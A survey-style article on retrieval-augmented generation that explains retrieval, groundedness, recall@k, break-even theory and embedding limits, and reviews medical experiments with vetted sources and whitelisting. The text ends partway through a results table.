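# Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Safeguard for AI Answers, and the Curation of the Documents It Relies On

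## How retrieval grounding works and what "safe output" means

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, documents to use when answering a question. The system searches a collection of documents for the few passages that best match the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. Without these passages, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. That knowledge stops at a certain date and includes little about private or local matters. Models also hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as facts.

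Operators adopt RAG mostly to get around these limits. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give the usual reasons: fewer hallucinations, newer information without retraining, and answers that cite their sources. They also describe the hope that a model working from clean documents will give clean answers. Much then depends on the document collection, or context store, which many studies call a knowledge base or corpus.

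### One question, start to finish

Suppose a regional health service runs a chatbot that draws on its own patient leaflets, and a patient types, "Can I have breakfast before my cholesterol test?" This invented case is similar to one in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024), in which a healthcare company wants its chatbot to answer only from articles it considers authoritative.

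Before a patient asks anything, software splits every leaflet into passages, because short texts are quicker to search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models use retrieved text, works with passages of about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If one sentence of the leaflet tells patients that they may eat, and the next makes an exception for people with a history of high triglycerides, a cut between the two leaves a passage that is wrong for those people. *LIT-RAGBench* counts such fragments among the situations that call for abstention, which means declining to answer because the documents do not contain the answer.

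The software then indexes the passages, either by keyword or by embedding. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. The standard scoring formula, BM25, ranks a passage higher when it contains more of the question's words, and gives rare words more weight. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever, the component that ranks passages, computes an embedding for the question and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. If the leaflet's wording is "no need to fast for a lipid profile", it shares almost no words with the patient's question, so a keyword search could easily miss it, but an embedding search would probably find it.

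Embedding retrieval doesn't always give better results than keyword retrieval, though. Lewis and colleagues tested embeddings and BM25, a keyword method, with the same model. On a set of real search-engine questions, the model's answer matched a reference answer exactly 44.0% of the time with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. On a task of checking claims against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better, 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because those claims are full of names, which word matching handles well. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also lists hybrid retrievers, which use both methods.

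When the question comes in, the system may first rewrite it as a search query. The retriever ranks the passages and returns the best k of them, often five or ten. The system then pastes these into the prompt, the text that the model receives. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of An and colleagues:

r = G(i, D, q)

Here q is the patient's question, D is the set of k retrieved passages, and i is the operator's instruction, such as "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents." G is the language model, also called the generator, and r is the response it produces from these three inputs. Without documents, the same model produces r = G(i′, q), where i′ is an instruction that doesn't mention documents. Any claimed improvement from RAG is relative to this no-retrieval baseline.

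Retrieval changes the input to G but not G itself, so the model can still draw on its parametric knowledge. An and colleagues found that models frequently add material from that knowledge even when instructed to use only the documents. This sometimes helps. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. But the patient asking about breakfast has no easy way to tell whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's parametric knowledge.

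Many newer systems repeat this path several times. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes "agentic" RAG, in which the model chooses when to search, which search tool to use and whether to search again. D then builds up over several rounds, and an error in an early round can carry into later ones. The last step still has the form above.

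### Where the method came from

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" dates from 2020, when Lewis and colleagues joined a retriever to BART, a text generator with about 400 million parameters, and trained the two together. Most current systems skip the joint training and put retrieved passages in the prompt of a general-purpose model.

In one of their experiments, they listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from each year's Wikipedia, and asked the system who held each office. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders and 4% for 2018 leaders. Swapping the index updated the answers without retraining, which helps explain the method's appeal, but it also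 means that an index from the wrong year gives wrong answers.

A year later, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to chat. Raters read 100 responses from each system on topics absent from its training conversations, and marked a response as a hallucination if any of it was factually incorrect. BART alone hallucinated in 68.2% of responses, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% for versions with retrieval. In one design, the rate rose from 7.9% with five documents to 19.8% with twenty-five. The raters were researchers from the laboratory that ran the study, and BART is tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much retrieval helps a 2026 model.

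### Four things "safe" can mean

Someone who calls the chatbot's output safe may have any of four things in mind.

Factual accuracy is the simplest of them. It means that the claims in the answer are true, and a reviewer with a good reference work can check them one by one.

Neutrality applies to questions on which informed people disagree, usually because their values differ. If a patient asks whether the law should allow assisted dying, a neutral answer sets out the main positions fairly and doesn't steer the patient toward one. Checking that each sentence is true won't show that an answer is neutral, because the answer may be biased by what it leaves out.

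Consistency with ethical rules means that the system follows the rules its operator has stated and applies them the same way in similar cases. The health service might forbid disclosing a sixteen-year-old's test results to a parent without the teenager's consent. A reviewer can spot a violation of that rule in a single answer, but needs many answers to similar requests to find out whether the chatbot applies it evenly.

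Finally, "safe" can mean that an answer does not help someone cause harm, as instructions for poisoning a person would. Declining a request for this reason is called refusal, as distinct from abstention, which is declining a harmless request because the documents do not contain the answer.

Surveys of the field use similar but not identical categories. Kenthapadi and colleagues treat truthfulness, safety and bias as separate dimensions of evaluation. Zhou and colleagues use six headings: factuality, robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses six, including safety, which Zhou and colleagues do not list separately. Neither list of six has a heading for applying ethical rules evenly. A report that calls a RAG system "trustworthy" may therefore not cover the sense of safety that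 a reader cares about.

An answer can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. The correct lethal dose of a common drug is dangerous in some hands because it is accurate. An answer that gives a parent a sixteen-year-old's true results is accurate but breaks the rule. An answer on assisted dying can contain only true sentences and still take a side if they all come from one campaign's briefing. A chatbot that gives equal room to the claim that vaccines cause autism is balanced, but it leaves the patient worse informed about a settled question. A system that consistently applies a bad rule repeats the mistake with every patient.

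In RAG, good documents affect accuracy more directly than they affect the other three. An and colleagues found that a model can give harmful answers even when the documents it is given are harmless.

### Grounded and true

Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer, whether or not those passages are true. RAG aims most directly at groundedness, which people often mistake for accuracy.

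*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for attribution. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The reader may have to make a small inference. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, the statement that he was 25 when it came out passes. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not assess whether s is true, which they think requires a separate judgement of the source's quality.

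Kenthapadi and colleagues make the same distinction from the operator's side. In their usage, a claim is grounded if it is supported by a knowledge base that the operator has chosen, and factual if it is supported by commonly accepted knowledge of the world. A correct and well-supported claim therefore counts as ungrounded if it contradicts the chosen knowledge base.

Suppose the health service used to require a twelve-hour fast before cholesterol tests, dropped the requirement two years ago, and never removed the old leaflet from the store. The retriever returns that leaflet, and the chatbot cites it when telling the patient to skip breakfast. The answer passes the "according to" test but is wrong. The leaflet is a superseded document, meaning it was correct when written but has since been replaced. If the model had ignored it and answered from parametric knowledge, the answer might well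 have been right, even though it was ungrounded.

Shuster and colleagues reported a real example. In a chat about the footballer Thierry Henry, their system described him as the current manager of the French club Monaco. The system had faithfully reproduced its source, a copy of Wikipedia made when Henry held the post, but he had since lost it.

Test results also show that the model with better general knowledge is not always better at keeping to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, scored the same models on recalling facts from memory, answering with a search engine, and keeping to a document supplied with the question. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 76.4% to 63.2% on memory and by 83.8% to 63.9% with search, but the older model was better at keeping to the document, by 74.2% to 69.0%. The tests use different questions,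 so the percentages can't be compared across tests, but the order of the two models can. An operator who picks a model for its general knowledge may not get the one that sticks most closely to the leaflets.

### Quality, relevance and novelty

Three properties of a store come up again and again in experiments, and they differ in what they are relative to.

Quality means how accurate, current, complete and unbiased the documents are, regardless of what anyone asks. Lewis and colleagues warned in their original paper that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

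Whether a passage is relevant depends on the question. Itai and colleagues define a relevant passage as one that contains evidence for the answer, which is stricter than requiring it to be on topic. For their test, they wrote irrelevant passages that share keywords with the question but offer no evidence. A leaflet on cholesterol-lowering drugs would be one such passage for the patient who wants breakfast.

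Novelty is how much a passage adds to what the model learned in training. A definition of cholesterol adds almost nothing for any current model, while the service's own rules on test preparation may add a great deal. The novelty of the same passage also differs between models. On questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly from memory and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, so a store built from Wikipedia would contain much more that is new to GPT-5 mini. Consistent with this, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reported that retrieved text significantly improved the accuracy of smaller models.

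A passage can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The old fasting leaflet fails only on quality. It is highly relevant to the patient's question, and it is also novel to a model trained on the current rule, though only because the information it adds is wrong.

### Recall@k and groundedness as measures

A wrong answer can come from bad retrieval or from bad use of good passages, and evaluators keep a separate measure for each.

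Recall@k scores the retriever. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines it as the fraction of all relevant documents that appear in the top k positions:

recall@k = relevant passages among the first k ÷ all relevant passages in the store

When each question has a single passage that answers it, average recall@k is the share of questions for which that passage is among the first k results. If 200 test questions have one such passage each, and the retriever places it in the first five for 170 of them, recall@5 is 85%. Raising k never lowers recall. In the claim-checking task of Lewis and colleagues, the top result came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. But a larger k also puts more irrelevant text in the prompt. Measuring recall@k requires someone to mark the right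 passages beforehand, and if a marked passage is out of date, retrieving it still counts as a success.

For groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, the usual formula appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

groundedness = claims supported by the retrieved passages ÷ all claims in the answer

An answer with four claims, three of them supported, scores 0.75. Cheng and colleagues instead fail the whole answer if any claim is unsupported. Both approaches normally use another language model as the judge, and it can be wrong. On 320 answers that people had also rated, the two judges Cheng and colleagues chose agreed with the human verdict about 76% and 72% of the time. Roughly four in five of those answers were grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed slightly more often. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges using a score that gives equal weight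 to recognizing grounded answers and catching ungrounded ones.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the formula also rewards saying little, because an answer with one safe claim scores 1.0 whatever it omits. Cheng and colleagues fix this by disqualifying answers that are grounded but too vague to meet the request. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) adds that a system free to choose its citations can score high with claims that are faithful to the wrong sources.

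Together, the two measures help locate a fault. Low recall suggests a problem in the index or the store. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats high recall with low groundedness as a sign that the system needs better re-ranking, a second pass that reorders the retrieved passages. There may be another cause, since a model that falls back on its parametric knowledge would produce the same pattern. Neither measure would catch the old fasting leaflet. If the test set marks it as the right passage, recall and groundedness are both perfect, and the error is found only when someone compares the leaflet with current guidance.

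## What theory says about when retrieval helps

A retrieved passage can correct a mistake the model would have made, or cause one it would have avoided, as the old fasting leaflet does. Whether retrieval raises accuracy overall depends on how often each happens and how much difference each makes.

### The break-even condition

Take a large set of test questions, and let p be the model's accuracy on them without retrieval. With retrieval, the questions fall into three groups. For a share q, the retrieved evidence is right, and accuracy is g. For a share w, the evidence is wrong, and accuracy is b. For the remainder, the passages have no bearing on the answer, and accuracy stays at p. Accuracy with retrieval is therefore

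qg + wb + (1 − q − w)p

Subtracting p shows the change that retrieval makes, and the change is positive if

q(g − p) > w(p − b)

The left side is what right evidence adds, and the right side is what wrong evidence costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of a health service's questions correctly on its own, 90% with right evidence and 20% with wrong evidence. The document store supplies right evidence for 70% of questions and wrong evidence for 10%. The gain is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and the loss is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so accuracy rises from 60% to 77%. If a stronger model gets 85% right on its own and the other numbers stay the same, the gain shrinks to 0.035, the loss grows to 0.065, and accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. Retrieval raises accuracy only if there are fewer than three wrong retrievals for every four right ones with the weaker model, and fewer than one for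 every thirteen with the stronger model.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) published a special case of this condition in *Decide Then Retrieve*. They assume that every retrieval is either right or wrong and that a model with wrong passages never answers correctly, so b is zero and the condition reduces to qg > p. Setting b to zero is too harsh, since one model in *RAGStress* (2026) still scored 27% when the documents contained factual errors, though that was well below its no-retrieval baseline.

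In their experiments, retrieval did help the stronger model less, as predicted. They tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on five question sets. Retrieval raised the smaller model's average score for exactly matching the reference answer from 22.8% to 35.8%, and the larger model's from 31.9% to 38.8%. On one of the five sets, the larger model's score fell from 25.4% to 22.9% with retrieval, although its score on a measure that gives credit for partial matches rose slightly.

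### What the condition leaves out

The biggest omission is mixed evidence. A retriever that returns ten passages will often return some that are right, some wrong and some irrelevant. In *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) varied the mix for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The model answered 43.8% of a set of trivia questions correctly with only irrelevant passages, 67.0% when a fifth of the passages were relevant, and 81.9% when all of them were. A little correct evidence therefore helps a lot when the rest is merely irrelevant. If the rest contradicts it, as when a search returns both the current leaflet and the old one, the result depends on which leaflet the model follows, and neither g nor b describes that case.

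It is also doubtful that accuracy stays at p when the passages are irrelevant to the answer. *The Power of Noise* reported that adding random documents to the prompt could raise accuracy by up to about 35%. Its experiments gave chat-tuned models plain text instead of the chat format they were tuned on. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) later found that the effect weakens or disappears under other experimental settings.

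Using a single p for all questions causes a further error. Retrievers probably find right passages most easily for well-documented subjects, which the model also knows best. If so, p is above average where the evidence is right and below average where it is wrong, and the formula overstates both the gain and the loss.

The condition also gives every error the same weight. A wrong parking charge counts as much as a wrong insulin dose, and so does an abstention, which may do no harm.

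### Why novelty matters

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if a model answers a fraction p of questions correctly without retrieval, a correct document can add at most 1 − p. If the model already answers 95% of questions about what cholesterol is correctly, the best possible leaflet adds five percentage points, while a wrong one could lower accuracy by up to 95. For the telephone number of the local blood-test clinic, p is close to zero, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from a correct leaflet.

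By this measure, a wrong document about such local facts does little harm, because the model was unlikely to answer correctly anyway. But the patient may still be worse off, because the chatbot gives a wrong number when it might have abstained without the document.

Retrieval therefore helps mostly with recent, private or local facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly lists timely, proprietary and "long-tail" information (facts that few texts mention). It adds two reasons for retrieval that don't depend on g − p. Readers may need citations, and some systems, such as compliance portals, have to answer from an official source even when the model could answer correctly without it.

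As models improve, p rises, and the general knowledge in a store loses value. *R³AG* (2026) describes trivia questions that a model could answer from its own knowledge, so retrieval could only mislead it. One response is to search only when the model is unsure. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which this cut API calls (requests to outside software) by about 40% without reducing accuracy. Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty by the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. At one setting, the larger Qwen model searched for 75% of questions and scored 40.5% on average, compared with 38.8% when it always searched, though part of the improvement may come from their changes to the search itself.

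However, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should search when the facts have changed. A model trained on thousands of web pages that state the old fasting rule may have high confidence in that rule, and would then skip the search that could correct the error.

### Benefit and detriment, token by token

Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of what happens inside a single answer. A language model writes one token at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability. Xu and colleagues treat the prediction with documents as a blend of two sets of probabilities, one from parametric knowledge and one from the retrieved text. In simplified notation, the blend depends on a subtraction:

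benefit − detriment = KL(R ‖ M) − KL(R ‖ M*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. R stands for the word patterns of the retrieved text, M for the model's own knowledge, and M* for the model's predictions once it has inferred the subject that the passages share. The benefit is large when the passages are novel, meaning that they differ greatly from the model's own knowledge. The detriment is large when the model still assigns the passages low probability after inferring their subject. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance from knowledge that conflicts with the text.

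They then derive an approximate test, under which the benefit outweighs the detriment if the blended prediction is closer to the retrieved text's prediction than to the model's own. Their method, Tok-RAG, runs the model with and without documents side by side and applies the test wherever the two versions choose different tokens. Tok-RAG raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B on three question sets from 52.0% to 56.1%. The test's score for identifying which version had the correct token ranged from 58 to 82 across models and tasks, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

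Neither term measures whether the retrieved text is true. The argument that a large difference means a large benefit assumes the retrieved text is perfect, but a false passage can differ from the model's knowledge just as much. In their question-answering experiments, Xu and colleagues mixed good passages with irrelevant ones, so the results are evidence about relevance but provide little information about documents that are relevant but wrong.

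### Statistical bounds on risk

An operator may care less about the average benefit than about how bad the answers could be. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on the system's risk. The operator runs the system on calibration questions with reference answers and gives each answer a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score estimates the system's true risk but could be too low by chance, so a formula adds a margin. The true risk then lies below the result with a chosen probability, 90% in the paper's experiments. If the average is 0.20, the bound is between 0.23 and 0.24 with 500 questions and about 0.21 with 5,000.

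This much holds for any model and any store, provided that live questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Kang and colleagues also prove that the bound for RAG is probably lower than the bound for the same model without retrieval, and here the assumptions are far stronger:

- The language model has a single attention layer, where current models have dozens, and the proof treats each retrieved example as one token.
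- The retriever distinguishes matching examples from non-matching ones better than chance, and does so with low variance.
- An example counts as good if it has the same meaning as the question. There is no category for one that matches the question and is false.

The guarantee is also modest when a system retrieves only a few passages, as most do. Even with a very large store, the proven probability that RAG has the lower bound is at most 1 − 25/(16k), where k is the number of retrieved examples. That is 69% for five examples and 90% for fifteen, before a further deduction for the quality of the language model.

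In tests with Llama-2-7B on four text-generation datasets, retrieval did lower the bound with all four retrievers, and retrieving more examples lowered it further. Shuster and colleagues saw the opposite in one of their chat systems, which hallucinated more when it had more documents. One reason may be that Kang and colleagues defined risk as one minus ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the wording of a reference text. "You must fast" and "you must not fast" overlap almost entirely, so a low risk by this measure doesn't mean that an answer is true.

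They also extend the bound to live questions that differ from the calibration set by a limited amount. They measure the difference as a Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound rose steadily with the distance and stayed informative up to 0.2. An operator seldom knows the distance, however. When the fasting rule changes, the calibration answers go out of date together with the leaflet, but a bound calculated from them looks as good as before.

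Later work models bad retrieval more explicitly, though still in very simple settings. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, treat retrieved texts as noisy examples in linear regression. Their analysis suggests that the noise limits what retrieval can achieve, and that clean examples have no such limit. Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, study a linear model that trains on retrieved data instead of reading it in a prompt. They split the expected error into a part for successful retrieval and a part for failed retrieval. From this they derive another form of break-even condition, a failure rate below which retrieval beats both using no extra data and using all of it.

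Theories differ on whether a larger store helps. In Kang and colleagues' analysis, it makes a good match more likely. In Lad and Hao's analysis, each added dataset is another that the retriever can choose by mistake, and retrieval eventually fails unless the right data are also further apart from the rest. This suggests that adding documents to a real store helps when they cover new material and hurts when they are near-copies, such as six editions of the fasting leaflet.

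### Limits of embedding search

A good document raises q only if the retriever finds it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that embedding search can't find every combination of documents. An embedding made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and every set of k documents that someone might want needs its own question point. If the wanted documents must beat all others by a clear margin, these points have to keep their distance from one another, and only so many fit. For n documents,

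d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, and γ is half the required gap in similarity scores. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, d must be at least 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of a hundred and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers and those in web-scale search usually fewer than 1,000, so a chatbot that fetches ten passages is well within this limit.

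Actual retrievers do much worse than the limit allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes. Two descriptions answer each question, such as who likes a certain food. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right descriptions in their top hundred, while BM25, the keyword method, came close to a perfect score. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced this pattern. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in a 46-document version of the test, BM25's score fell by almost 90%, to below that of most embedding models.

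Research from 2026 attributes retrieval failures mainly to causes other than the number of dimensions. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that a nearly optimal margin needs a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the number of documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took existing models' document embeddings on 20 datasets and calculated the ideal embedding for each query. These ideal embeddings gave a recall of 95% or more on nearly all the datasets, while the models' own query embeddings rarely gave more than 50%, even after extra training. On LIMIT, one model learned its training queries perfectly but reached 6.8% on new ones.

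The weak part, then, seems to be turning a question into an embedding. Wikum and colleagues also construct a task on which a small network could do this perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn it. Their proof shows that such tasks exist, but not whether ordinary questions are among them.

One way around this problem is to store several embeddings per document, one for each token. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove that some ranking tasks need exponentially large embeddings when each document has only one, but only a moderately sized set when it has several. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a retriever of this kind scored 99.8% on new LIMIT questions after training. Another way is to have a language model re-rank a short list. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents from the small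 version of LIMIT at once, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

A document that the retriever misses is at best wasted. At worst, a similar but wrong passage takes its place, and the question moves from q to w. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that standard retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple tests on the embeddings can predict these blind spots.

### Binding the model more tightly to its documents

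Since models often fall back on parametric knowledge, many researchers try to make them follow the documents more closely. The break-even condition shows what this does. Suppose the model follows its documents on a share t of the questions for which they offer an answer, right or wrong, and uses its own knowledge otherwise. Suppose also that right evidence, when followed, always gives a right answer, and wrong evidence a wrong one. Then g = t + (1 − t)p and b = (1 − t)p, and the change in accuracy from retrieval becomes

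t × [q(1 − p) − wp]

The bracketed term depends on the store, the retriever and the model's own knowledge. Binding the model more tightly to the retrieved text raises t, which increases the size of the gain or loss. With p = 0.60 and the earlier store (q = 0.70, w = 0.10), raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the gain from 11 points to about 20. With a bad store (q = 0.30, w = 0.50), the same change increases the loss from 9 points to about 16.

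Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, present a method of this kind that needs no retraining. For every token, the model makes two predictions, one from the question and the documents together and one from the documents alone. The method combines them as a weighted geometric mean:

combined(i) ∝ full(i)^(1 − η) × documents(i)^η

Here i is a candidate token. At η = 0 the result is ordinary RAG, and as η approaches 1 the prediction depends only on the documents. Suppose the chatbot has written "Before your test, you should", and the next word is either "eat" or "fast". The full prediction gives "eat" 60%, but the old leaflet alone gives it 10%. With η = 0.5, "eat" drops to 29%, so the chatbot tells the patient to fast.

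The weight η changes from token to token, rising when the two predictions disagree and when the retriever rates the passages as highly relevant. In one biography, it stayed below 0.15 on words such as "the" and "was" and reached 0.66 on a year of birth. With Llama-3-8B and a snapshot of Wikipedia, the method raised exact-match accuracy on search-engine questions from 41.2% to 47.6%, and the share of supported facts in biographies from 71.2% to 84.5%. The method also doubled the time per token. Wikipedia is a fairly good store for such questions, so these results mostly show the benefit of tighter binding.

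A method could escape the trade-off if it followed correct documents more closely than incorrect ones. The relevance score in Grounded Decoding partly does this, because it lets the model follow the passages less closely when they match the question poorly. But Shihab and colleagues note that the score does not check facts, and that their method may faithfully reproduce incorrect content. The old fasting leaflet matches the patient's question very well, and it contradicts what an up-to-date model would otherwise write. Both raise η, so the method makes the model follow the leaflet most closely where the leaflet is wrong.

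## Experiments on vetted sources and factual errors

If a model repeats whatever its document store contains, an obvious precaution is to fill the store with documents that experts have checked. Many of the experiments on this come from medicine, because researchers can mark answers against its official guidelines.

### A cancer centre's pages and a Google search

In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) collected 62 questions in Japanese that patients might ask about cancer. Half came from the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review. The other half were based on posts from Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site, about topics that the centre's website doesn't cover. They put each question once to six chatbots. Three used GPT-3.5 and three used GPT-4, both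 OpenAI models. With each model, one chatbot drew on the centre's pages, one on the top Google results, and one on no documents.

A response counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm. For example, when asked which mushroom works best against cancer, GPT-4 named turkey tail, although there is no good evidence for it. It gave this answer both with Google results and with no documents.

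The paper's abstract gives hallucination rates of 6% and 10% for the chatbots that used Google. Those figures cover only the 31 questions that the centre's website answers, and they count an unanswered question as one without an error. Over all 62 questions, the results were:

| Chatbot | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of all questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
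| GPT-4, centre's pages | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, centre's pages | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4, Google results | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

Most of the errors with Google results came from topics outside the centre's website. On those topics, GPT-4 gave 16 answers with Google results and hallucinated in 6 of them (38%). With no documents, it gave 31 answers and hallucinated in 11 (35%). Google results made GPT-4 answer less often on these topics but did not make its answers more reliable.

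On topics the website covers, GPT-4 hallucinated in none of 22 answers with the centre's pages, 2 of 14 with Google results and 12 of 31 with no documents. The difference between the centre's pages and no documents is much too large to be chance, but the difference between the centre's pages and Google is small enough that it could be. The lead of the centre's pages over Google therefore comes mainly from questions the chatbot left unanswered.

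Even so, 22 clean answers don't establish an error rate of zero. A chatbot that errs 13% of the time would give 22 clean answers in a row about once in twenty attempts. The marking also depended largely on one person. According to the abstract, two clinicians reviewed every response independently, but according to the body of the paper, one author classified the responses and consulted a second about doubtful cases.

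### The price in unanswered questions

With the centre's pages, GPT-4 left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. It was right to abstain on 31, because the pages had no answer. The website did answer the other nine, but either the search missed the answer or the model failed to use it. With the same pages, GPT-3.5 wrongly abstained only once but hallucinated twice. How often a chatbot abstains therefore depends on the model as well as the document store.

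Whether it is better to have fewer errors or more answers depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose an answer without a hallucination earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a hallucination loses c points. GPT-4 then scores 22 with the centre's pages, 22 − 8c with Google results and 39 − 23c with no documents. Google results are worse than the centre's pages for any positive c, because they led to the same number of hallucination-free answers but eight more hallucinations. The centre's pages are better than no documents if c is above 17/23, or about 0.74. A false answer about cancer probably does more harm than a good one does good, which favours the vetted pages. GPT-3.5 with the centre's pages scores 28 − 2c, which beats the more cautious GPT-4 if c is below 3.

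This calculation makes all the chatbots look slightly better than they are, because it counts vague answers as clean. It also treats abstentions as harmless, but a patient who gets no answer may turn to a less reliable website. In 18 of the 116 abstentions, though, the chatbot offered some other help, such as referring the patient to a cancer support centre.

Tests that give no credit for abstaining can make a careful system look bad. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, two models scored slightly lower on comprehension, reasoning and recall when they were given excerpts from HIV guidelines, partly because they sometimes declined to answer when the excerpts lacked the information. After the researchers removed the questions where models had reported missing information, retrieval raised the scores of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on complex questions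 but still lowered them on simple ones.

### Whitelisting

An operator who can't build a vetted store can restrict a web search to a whitelist, a list of approved sources. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this with three versions of Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity. They used 130 questions based on guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Half asked for facts, and half described a patient and asked what to do. Each version answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with access to only the academy's website and its journals' site. Two neurologists rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

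Whitelisting raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, from 80% to 88% for Sonar-Pro, and from 81% to 89% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. Adding the whitelist to the basic version helped nearly as much as upgrading to Sonar-Pro, which used the same underlying model but could read more sources at once.

Whitelisting had a less impressive effect on wrong answers. It cut the basic version's rate, which was 12% on the open web, by about a third, but barely changed the rate for the two stronger versions. Their gain came almost entirely from answers that would otherwise have been rated "inaccurate", meaning somewhat incomplete or containing small errors. Harmful and misleading answers were rated "wrong", so for the stronger versions whitelisting did more to fix minor flaws than to prevent dangerous answers. Answers that didn't address the question were also rated "wrong",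 so the ratings don't show how many of the wrong answers were abstentions.

Masanneck and colleagues also looked at which sources each answer cited. Answers from the basic version had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site. They found no significant effect for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. These are correlations, and a hard question may lead to both poor sources and a poor answer. The comparison with and without the whitelist is better evidence because it uses the same questions.

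### The same model with and without a guideline

The Sonar experiment had no version without retrieval. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested five models both ways in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions on the German guideline for mouth cancer, and each model answered them with and without passages from the guideline. Their retriever combined keyword and embedding search, re-ranked the results and gave the model the five highest-ranked passages. The right passage was among those five for 92% of questions.

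Another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, compared every answer with a reference answer. It scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the answer contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or made up specifics. Across the five models, the hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%. The researchers later added 25 questions on the same guideline.

| Model | Hallucinations, without → with guideline | Accuracy gain, first 50 questions | Accuracy gain, 25 added questions |
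|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | 0.94 | 1.24 |
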